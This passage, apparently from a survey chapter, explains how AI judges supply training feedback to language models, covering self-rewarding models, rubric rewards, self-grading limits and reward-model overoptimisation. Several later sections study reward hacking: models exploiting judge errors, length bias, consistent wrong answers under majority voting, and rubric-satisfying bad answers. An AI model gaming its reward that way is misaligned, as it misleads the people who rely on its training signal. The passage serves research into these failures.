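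The judge of the student's own size agreed with human raters on only 62.7% of summary comparisons, compared with 78.0% for the large judge. More surprisingly, the students trained with the two judges did about equally well, and the difference between 68% and 71% could be chance. A fairly inaccurate judge can apparently still give useful training feedback, probably because many of its errors are scattered and cancel out, as they do among human raters. Accuracy still matters somewhat, since in a separate test with two students, the one trained on labels that agreed more often with human raters did significantly better.

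Direct scoring drops the reward model altogether. While the student is training, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings weighted by the judge's probabilities:

s = Σ i · P(i)

If the judge gives a 50% probability to a rating of 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the score is the weighted average, 7.7, which the researchers rescale to lie between −1 and 1. A reward model becomes less reliable as the student's answers drift away from its training data. Direct scoring avoids this problem, but the judge has to read every answer during training. Evaluators preferred the student trained with direct scoring 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model built from the same small judge's labels.

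For helpful dialogue, the direct judge and the student before training had identical parameters. After training, the student still beat its earlier version in 66% of comparisons. The prompts were the only outside information added, so the training must have brought out answers that the model could already recognise as better but didn't usually write. Gains of this kind level off once the model can no longer tell which of its answers are better.

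People contributed the Reddit posts, the conversations and the reference summaries on which the summarising student model first trained. Human raters also influenced the judge, because Lee and colleagues tried several wordings of its instructions and kept those that produced the most agreement with the raters. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 77.4% of the time when given detailed instructions. Adding eight worked examples reduced this to 69.8%.

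### Judges that improve during training

The judges described so far stayed fixed while the student models improved. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, and that a frozen judge limits what the student can learn. They used one model, Llama 2 70B, as both student and judge, hoping that progress in one role would carry over to the other.

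The model was first trained on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading in which the scores matched human rankings. In each later round, a fixed model wrote new prompts, and the current model wrote four answers to each and graded them. It gave each answer up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The first of the paper's three iterations was the initial training on human data, so the model learned from its own grades only twice.

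| Stage | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | Agreement of its grades with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | not reported | 65.1% |
| Iteration 1: human-written answers and grading examples | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| Iteration 2: first round of its own grades | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Iteration 3: second round of its own grades | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The judge improved along with the student, but most of the improvement came from the human-ranked grading examples, which raised its agreement with human rankings by 13.6 percentage points. The two rounds of self-grading added 3.0 more. The win rates probably overstate the student's gains, because answers became 2.3 times as long between the first and third iterations and judges tend to favour length. However, the researchers' own blind comparison on 50 instructions was consistent with GPT-4's verdicts. Mathematics benefited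 little, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-graded rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has. The wording of the grading instructions was also a substantial human contribution. With an alternative five-point scale that the team tried early on, the judge agreed with human rankings only 26.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% with the scale they adopted.

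After the initial grading examples, that procedure trains the model to grade only indirectly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own written judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. For each prompt, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote seven answers and judged each eleven times. The meta-judge compared judgments of the answer whose scores varied most, and the team then used DPO to train the model on good and bad examples of both judgments and answers. To keep answers from growing longer, the team picked the shortest answer with a near-top score. After four rounds, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without the meta-judge reached 35.5%, so about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on it.

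When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge initially preferred the higher one 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. After two rounds, the model's average score for a fixed set of answers had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judging role in only the first two of the four rounds, and its improved agreement with human rankings did not last. This could be expected, because the meta-judge had no more outside evidence than the judge it was correcting. The model had also started with the grading examples from the self-rewarding work, so human rankings still influenced its training.

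*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train an AI judge without human preference labels. Suppose a user asks for the causes of the First World War. A model writes a normal answer, then invents a related request, such as one for the causes of the Second World War, and writes a good answer to that. The second answer is fluent but doesn't address the original request, so the correct verdict is known in advance. The judge writes up to 15 judgments of the pair, and the researchers fine-tune it on one that reaches the correct verdict. In the next round, the improved judge produces correct judgments for harder pairs.

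Five rounds of training raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, from 75.4% to 88.3%. Training the same model as a judge on human-labelled data gave 85.6%, although a conventional reward model built on that data reached 88.8%. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% on difficult chat comparisons, but only from 78.5% to 81.0% on reasoning. The training pairs may explain this, because their worse answers respond to a slightly different question, which is a different kind of failure from a subtle mistake in an argument. Agreement with MT-Bench, a set of human preferences, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

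The method still needed requests written by people, including 20,582 from real conversations with chatbots. It also started with a Llama model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) applies a similar idea to judges of answers about images. It treats the majority answer as correct for closed questions and inserts errors into good answers for open ones.

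### Judges that reason before they score

When the correct verdict is known, an AI judge can be trained by reinforcement learning. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 22,000 pairs of answers. For 17,000 pairs, it used everyday requests and produced the worse answer from an altered version of the request, as the Self-Taught Evaluator does. The other 5,000 were for mathematics problems, where the worse answer reached the wrong result. The judge reasons at any length, then names the better answer. It can receive a reward of 1 only if it chooses correctly with the answers in both orders, which discourages it from favouring whichever answer comes first.

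J1 trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common algorithm for reasoning models. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If six of eight judgments are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the reasoning behind right judgments more likely and that behind wrong ones less likely, and it penalizes each mistake more when mistakes are rarer. The judge learned to set out criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the candidates against it, though nobody had supplied examples of such reasoning.

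J1 training made Llama 3.3 70B better at spotting correct answers, raising its accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs from tests with definite answers. Its agreement with the preferences of Chatbot Arena users barely changed, rising from 65.9% to 66.3%. Much larger reasoning models did only slightly better on those preferences, with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 reaching 68.0%. Reasoning clearly helps find errors, but it may not reveal which of two acceptable answers a particular user preferred. J1 still depends on human-written requests and on the reference answers to its mathematics problems.

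### Rubric rewards

For many questions it is possible to list what a good answer should contain even though no program can check it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model a question and a reference answer and has it write a rubric for that question. The criteria fall into four categories: essential facts or safety checks, important reasoning, optional matters of style, and common pitfalls. Each criterion has a weight. A judge can then mark the criteria one at a time, and a simple way to combine the marks is

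reward = Σ wᵢ · mᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of a criterion and mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria: telling the reader to seek urgent care (weight 5), explaining why (3) and being brief (1). An answer that is brief and recommends urgent care without explaining why scores 6/9, or 0.67.

A judge with a rubric has an easier job than one told only to prefer the better answer. It doesn't need to know that chest pain can be an emergency, because the rubric includes that fact. Here, that knowledge comes mostly from the reference answer, so if a student finds a better treatment than the reference recommends, the judge may well mark it down. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, keep the human source explicit by using feedback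 from subject specialists.

Rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, points out that such a check gives full marks to a correct result even if the steps were faulty, while a rubric can penalise those steps. In one experiment it covers, training on both checkable problems and rubric-marked open questions worked better than training on either alone. The Chinese company Moonshot combined the two differently for Kimi K2, its 2025 open-weight model. Kimi K2 compared its own answers using rubrics, some written by people, and Moonshot kept updating the model's judgment with results from tasks with checkable answers.

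A fixed rubric becomes uninformative once most answers satisfy it, so several systems from 2026 revise the rubric too. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) develops rubrics together with an agent's harness, the software that gives the agent its tools and instructions. Its judge marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable, and does not estimate whether the agent succeeded overall. For every violation, it must quote the offending action exactly, so that a person or a program can confirm that it took place. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites another such system, EvoLM, whose rubrics evolve along with the model.

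When the rubric changes, scores can rise because the answers have improved or because the criteria have become easier. *Reward Engine* (2026) avoids this problem by revising the reward before it is used. It tests the reward on counterexamples, accepts a repair only if the repaired version still handles the earlier cases, and then freezes the reward. This keeps scores comparable, but a fixed reward also makes it easier for a model to learn to score well without doing the task.

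### How often the judges are right

The table shows how often two judges gave the verdict that each source treats as correct. Guessing would score 50%. The PaLM figures are the best Lee and colleagues obtained with any wording.

| Domain | What settles the correct verdict | Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Paid raters | PaLM 2 Large, 2023 | 78.0% |
| Helpful dialogue | Crowdworkers | PaLM 2 Large, 2023 | 69.1% |
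| Harmless dialogue | Crowdworkers | PaLM 2 Large, 2023 | 72.1% |
| General chat | Chatbot Arena users | J1 70B, 2025 | 66.3% |
| Competition mathematics | Reference answers | J1 70B, 2025 | 86.0% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | Reference answers | J1 70B, 2025 | 79.0% |
| Graduate-level science | Answers written by specialists | J1 70B, 2025 | 65.9% |
| Short programs | Test cases | J1 70B, 2025 | 66.0% |

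Only the science row uses specialists as the standard, but they wrote the answer key and did not grade the competing answers. Both judges are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and current judges probably do much better on the questions with definite answers.

The highest possible score is lower in the preference rows because people disagree with one another. Suppose every pair of summaries split raters 84 to 16. Two raters would then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and a judge that always sided with the majority would match a single rater 84% of the time, the highest score possible. A judge that scored between 73% and 84% would predict a rater's choice better than another rater could.

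PaLM 2's 78.0% agreement with human raters on summaries seems slightly better than the 73–77% agreement among people on this dataset. However, Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on comparisons where the human rater had been highly confident, while the human figure covers the whole dataset. People would presumably also agree more often on the clear cases, so the judge may have no advantage.

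Of the first three senses of exceeding human supervision, the evidence best supports the first, that AI feedback is cheaper and more plentiful. It gives some support to the second, that AI feedback is more accurate than a typical rater. Human evaluators judged models trained on AI labels to be as good as models trained on human labels on two of Lee and colleagues' tasks, and better on harmlessness. However, the human labels for harmlessness came from crowdworkers on an earlier Anthropic project, who may have applied a different standard. The evidence here does not support the third sense, that AI feedback beats the best experts. J1's judgments contradicted the specialists' answers on about a third of the science pairs, and even a judge that matched every answer would only have equaled the specialists.

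## How much a model can gain by grading its own answers

When a model trains on its own grades, as in the self-rewarding experiments, the source of any improvement isn't obvious. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The model's grades come only from its own parameters, the prompts and chance. If it has no information about the year a treaty took effect, it cannot learn the year by grading its own guesses, however many it grades.

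Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the theorem but argue that a model can improve without new information, because some of the information it contains is hard to extract. For example, the number 8,051 determines its factors, so finding them takes no further information. It does take a search, whereas checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. If a model can recognise good answers more easily than it can write them, training can make it write them more often.

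### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use the word sharpening for any process that shifts a model towards the answers it scores highest itself. Their theorems use a very simple score, the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to the whole response:

r_self(y|x) = log π_start(y|x)

A model can easily compute the probability of a given response. Finding the response with the highest probability is intractable in the worst case, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Greedy decoding, a common shortcut, takes the most probable token at each step and can miss the best response. Suppose a model starts with approach A 60% of the time and approach B 40% of the time. A leads to three responses with equal probability, so each has a probability of 20%. B leads to one particular response 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of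 36%. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces one of the 20% responses.

With this score as the reward, the solution of the RLHF objective becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

For β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, the probability of the best response rises from 36% to 52%. Once a response has more than half the probability, greedy decoding always finds it.

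The amount of sampling this takes depends on how often the starting model already writes its best response, y*. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, averaged over prompts:

C = E[1 / π_start(y*(x)|x)]

If the model writes y* 1% of the time on every prompt, C is 100. If it writes y* half the time on half the prompts and 0.1% of the time on the rest, C is 501, with almost all of that coming from the hard prompts. In the worst case, when the model spreads its probability almost evenly, C can be as large as the number of possible responses.

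In their framework, training succeeds if the trained model gives y* a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. For δ below one half, any method that works by sampling responses and looking up their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of at least the order of

C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

where |Π| is the number of candidate models that training chooses among. A plain method comes close to this limit: sample many responses to each prompt, keep the most probable one, and fine-tune on it. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C, but only if the set of candidate models has additional structure.

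These theorems guarantee only that the model will produce the response to which it assigns the highest probability, which may still be wrong. The evidence that this response tends to be right comes from experiments. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat greedy decoding. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions of competition problems than to its incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses also improved the models, so at least part of the benefit remains without the extra sampling.

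### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's own judgment can add. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers, and let f_g be the distribution of those answers after a judge g has filtered or reweighted them. The generation–verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

For self-improvement, f and g are the same model. The gap shows how much there is to gain before any training takes place.

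Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and, as a judge, accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 right and 12 wrong, so 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 35 percentage points over the model's original accuracy. If training reproduces this mixture exactly and the judge stays as good as before, 75 of the next 100 answers are right. The judge accepts an average of 67.5 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 93% of the accepted answers are right. Under these assumptions, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so accuracy approaches 100%.

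That result assumes that the judge has a new chance to catch every kind of mistake in each round. Suppose that 10 of the original 60 wrong answers come from a misunderstanding that also affects the model's judging. If the model accepts those answers as often as right ones, the ratio of right answers to these wrong ones stays at 40 to 10, and accuracy levels off at 80%. If it accepts all of them, they gradually replace the right answers.

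| Round | Accuracy, no shared errors | Accuracy, judge accepts 90% of shared errors | Accuracy, judge accepts all shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 65% | 64% |
| 2 | 93% | 76% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% | 74% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 80% | 58% |

In the last column, accuracy peaks in round three and then falls, although the judge applies the same standard throughout. The judge slightly prefers the error it shares with the model, and the effect compounds over the rounds, much as RLHF amplifies a slight preference for flattery. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

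Song and colleagues found that results generally improved when they kept only answers that passed more than one verification method. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a stricter filter. The model infers the question from its solution and compares it with the original question, looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and then checks that the solution is complete and correct. It repeats each check several times, and a solution enters the training data only if it passes every time. Repeating the checks helps catch errors that the model misses only some of the time, but not errors it misses every time.

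### Where models have a gap and where they don't

Song and colleagues measured the gap on base models, which are trained only to predict text. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. On school-level and competition mathematics, the gap was zero or negative with almost every way of judging for some of the smaller models, including Llama 2 7B, even though they solved a fair number of problems.

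For larger models, Song and colleagues divided the gap on each question by the remaining room for improvement. This relative gap grew steadily with the computation spent on pretraining, provided the model explained its verdict before giving a score. They conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because a model that already answers well has less to gain and makes subtler mistakes.

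Other tasks gave very different results. The table shows figures for the Qwen-2 models on trivia from the Natural Questions dataset and on 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles.

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
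| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The trivia result fits the information objection, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. The sudoku result is more surprising. Checking a finished grid takes only a few simple rules, yet only the largest model benefited, so an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw mathematical checking during pretraining but little or no sudoku checking.

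Gains shrank quickly with repeated rounds. For Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on school-level mathematics fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for all sizes. Part of the early improvement in the two smaller models came from learning the required answer format.

Song and colleagues also measured the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is correct, known as pass@k. Pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k. The models became more reliable on a single attempt but lost some of the correct answers they had found only occasionally, possibly because they failed to recognise those answers as correct when judging. This is a serious problem for any later training, which can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

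### An equation for the levelling off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this saturation with two equations. U_S is the average negative log-probability of an answer that the model writes, and U_V is the same quantity for the answer it selects from several of its own. Lower values mean greater confidence. The gap G = U_S − U_V drives both:

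dU_S/dt = −a · k · (G − G∞)

dU_V/dt = −c · k · (G − G∞)

Here t is training time, k sets the overall speed, and a and c set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, with a greater than c. G∞ is the gap at which progress stops. Both quantities approach their limits exponentially, and the solver ends at

U_S(∞) = U_S(0) − a/(a − c) · (G(0) − G∞)

If U_S starts at 1.00, U_V at 0.80 and G∞ is 0.05, a solver that improves twice as fast as its verifier ends at 0.70. If the verifier never improves, the solver ends at 0.85. The solver therefore improves more when the verifier also learns, but its total gain is still finite.

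Exponential curves explained over 90% of the variation across ten rounds of training Phi-4-mini. This is weaker support than it sounds, because training directly minimises U_V, and many processes that level off look exponential. Confidence is also only a stand-in for correctness, although the two improved together here. Without reference answers, self-training raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 30.3% to 45.1% on competition problems and from 73.4% to 88.5% on school-level ones. Both gains are on the problems it trained on.

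Sun and colleagues then replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On competition problems, this added another 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On school-level problems, where DeepSeek-V3 was only slightly better than the self-trained students, it raised one model's score by 0.1 points and lowered the other's by 0.8. It made little difference whether the outside answers were introduced early, late or evenly through training.

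### Rewards from majority votes and confidence

A model can grade itself without writing a verdict. In majority voting, it solves a problem many times, and every response that reaches the most common answer gets a reward of 1. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) proposes taking a new vote from the current model at every step, and predicts that this will help as long as voting still gives a positive generation–verification gap. Other methods reward confidence. Self-certainty, for example, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response, so it is high when the model strongly favours a few tokens at each step.

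He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what these rewards do to a single problem. If a share p of the responses reach the majority answer, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective with this reward raises the share to

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a 40% share becomes 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training steps move only part of the way to these values, but the share still converges to 100% if the majority answer never changes and every step increases its share. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. On 22 problems, the model kept its initial answer and its confidence in that answer increased. It switched from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

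On a full training set, training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The most stable settings found delayed this collapse only until about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The form of the collapse depends on the reward. Rewarding the raw probability of a response produces very short responses, since each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding average confidence per token encourages repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Under majority voting, the model learns to put a wrong but consistent answer in the final answer box, according to *Co-rewarding* (2025). Its written reasoning and its performance on other tasks stay largely intact.

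Majority voting still works better early on than the formula suggests. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to training on many problems in one update. In their measurements, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest. Correct labels tend to push the shared parameters in a common direction, while wrong votes on unrelated problems push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel.

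To test this, they estimated the cosine between the average update from a given reward and the average update from true answers. The cosine is 1 when the two updates point the same way and negative when they point in opposing directions. For majority votes, it was about 1 in all five models. When they reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they reversed 20% by a shared rule, penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, it fell to 0.29. Reversing 31% by the same rule lowered it to −0.13, so training would have pushed the model away from correct answers. The number of wrong labels evidently matters much less than whether the errors have something in common.

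In training runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 20 steps raised single-answer accuracy on 500 competition problems by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Training with votes had mostly taught the model to reach in one attempt the answers it could already reach by voting, as expected from sharpening.

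Twenty steps is also far too few to reveal the later collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports much longer training on several models and subjects. Majority voting remained stable only for a mathematics-specialised model trained on mathematics problems, and self-certainty collapsed even there after about 200 steps. These rewards therefore seem useful for a short time, when the starting model's majority answers are mostly right and its mistakes are unrelated to each other. He et al. also found that training with these rewards did not collapse on very small datasets, even when every initial majority answer was wrong.

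### Model collapse and keeping the original data

Self-graded training selects among a model's outputs, but training on them without selection causes a different kind of damage, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) named model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained each generation of a model on text from the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and the quality of the text eventually deteriorated.

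Random sampling alone can make successive models lose rare topics. Suppose a model mentions a certain rare disease in 1% of the documents it generates, and its successor trains on 100 documents sampled at random from the model's output. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, a successor that copied the frequencies in its training data would never mention the disease, and neither would any later generation trained the same way. Larger samples slow the loss but don't reverse it.

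Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers needn't discard the original data at each generation. When they kept it and added the new outputs, the models did not collapse. In their analysis of linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace old, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-generation value if the data accumulate.

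Keeping the original data is a good way to address the loss of rare content, and developers are likely to do it anyway. But a judge can't use that data to determine which new answers are right, so keeping it doesn't remove the limit on what a model can gain by grading itself. Song and colleagues cite evidence that filtering with a reliable verifier can also prevent this kind of degradation.

### Training a verifier with the solution in view

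A judge can also improve by learning from evidence it won't have later. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that a model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution until it sees a correct one. With the correct solution, it only has to compare the two.

One method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher sees a problem, an attempted solution and the reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Training also rewards correct verdicts. Once trained, the student works without reference solutions. Training the student to imitate the teacher's written feedback instead brought no gain, probably because the student never practised continuing from its own text.

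In the tests, a Qwen3-8B model wrote a solution, and the verifier either accepted it or explained what was wrong so the model could revise it, for up to 20 rounds. "Hard" problems are those Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, and "hardest" problems are those it never solved in 32 attempts.

| Solver and verifier | Hard mathematics | Hard science | Hardest science |
|---|---|---|---|
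| Qwen3-8B with untrained verifier | 20.6% | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with trained verifier | 27.4% | 42.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-32B without a verifier | 17.8% | 25.1% | 8.9% |

On the hardest mathematics problems, the smaller model with the trained verifier scored 5.5%, compared with 2.7% for the larger model alone. The larger model did not revise its answers, so the difference reflects both a good verifier and extra computation. Comparing the trained verifier with the untrained one is a better test of the training, and there the improvement is modest for hard mathematics and very large for science.

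Wu and Raghunathan also used the verifier to train the model that writes the solutions. They started with a version that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning on checked answers. In further training, the model received the verifier's feedback between attempts and a reward if its final answer was correct. Its first-attempt accuracy without the verifier rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard mathematics and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training did not improve accuracy.

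The information objection doesn't apply to this procedure, because the reference solutions add outside knowledge. Wu and Raghunathan tested how much the solutions contribute by letting the model criticise its own attempts without seeing them. Across both sets of mathematics problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% reached with the trained verifier. After 20 rounds of revision, the trained verifier had a clearer advantage, at 43.3% against 39.4%. Even the version without solutions still needed an answer key, because its reward depended on matching the known final answer.

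## What goes wrong when a model is trained against an AI judge

When there is no answer key, a model learns to write whatever its judge scores highly, including answers the judge overrates. Early in training this does little damage, because most higher-scoring answers are better. As training continues, the judge's mistakes account for more of the highest scores. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a model can be optimised before that happens.

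### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined true quality. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

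They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, which means writing n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how much true reward early optimisation brings, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at the best stopping point, d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the true reward has fallen back to its starting value.

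If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can use the distance to calculate the number of answers, n.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

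In this example, choosing among 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing among 10. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000.

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the real share of any increase in score is

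Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the variance of the noise is one third that of quality, 75% of each increase in the score is, on average, a real improvement. Noise alone therefore makes the true reward rise more slowly than the score, but doesn't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping.

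Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A student with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, which is mildly reassuring about stronger students. The KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

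### Larger judges, more data and rubrics

The same rise and fall appears in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure true quality, and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted them well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result is weak evidence for the logarithm in that curve.

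Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can never exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit that data sets by 37%. If only 1% are relevant, the rise is 84%, which is still small for 500 times as much data. The formula also implies a stopping rule, which is to let K grow in step with the logarithm of the data.

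In their experiments, the peak true reward did grow roughly as √log M, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, so nobody has yet tested the stopping rule on a full training run.

A judge with a rubric is less likely to be swayed by a confident tone, but the model being trained can satisfy every item and still write a bad answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the judge's most important ability is telling excellent answers from good ones, because a model in training soon stops writing poor ones. They wrote rubric items from the differences between pairs of strong answers, which reduced overoptimisation.

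### Refreshing the judge

If a judge fails on answers unlike its training data, an obvious remedy is to label some of the student's new answers and retrain the judge on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a reinforcement-learning run of total distance d into k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total true reward is

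k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the gain from refreshing. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and d is 2.7, two rounds add about 0.9 to a reward that would otherwise be about 1.4. The formula cannot hold for very many rounds, because the predicted reward would grow without limit. Refreshing does not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without the new labels, which are the expensive part. Its reward model also estimates the average score that the student's answers to a prompt will get. Answers that score well above this estimate become good examples for retraining the reward model, those well below it become bad examples, and the rest are dropped. The reward model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and students trained with the improved model also did somewhat better.

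This gain is small. The reward model also picks its own training examples, so it can reinforce its own mistakes, as other self-grading models do. New labels from people, or from a judge with different weaknesses, could correct those mistakes.

### Position, length and style

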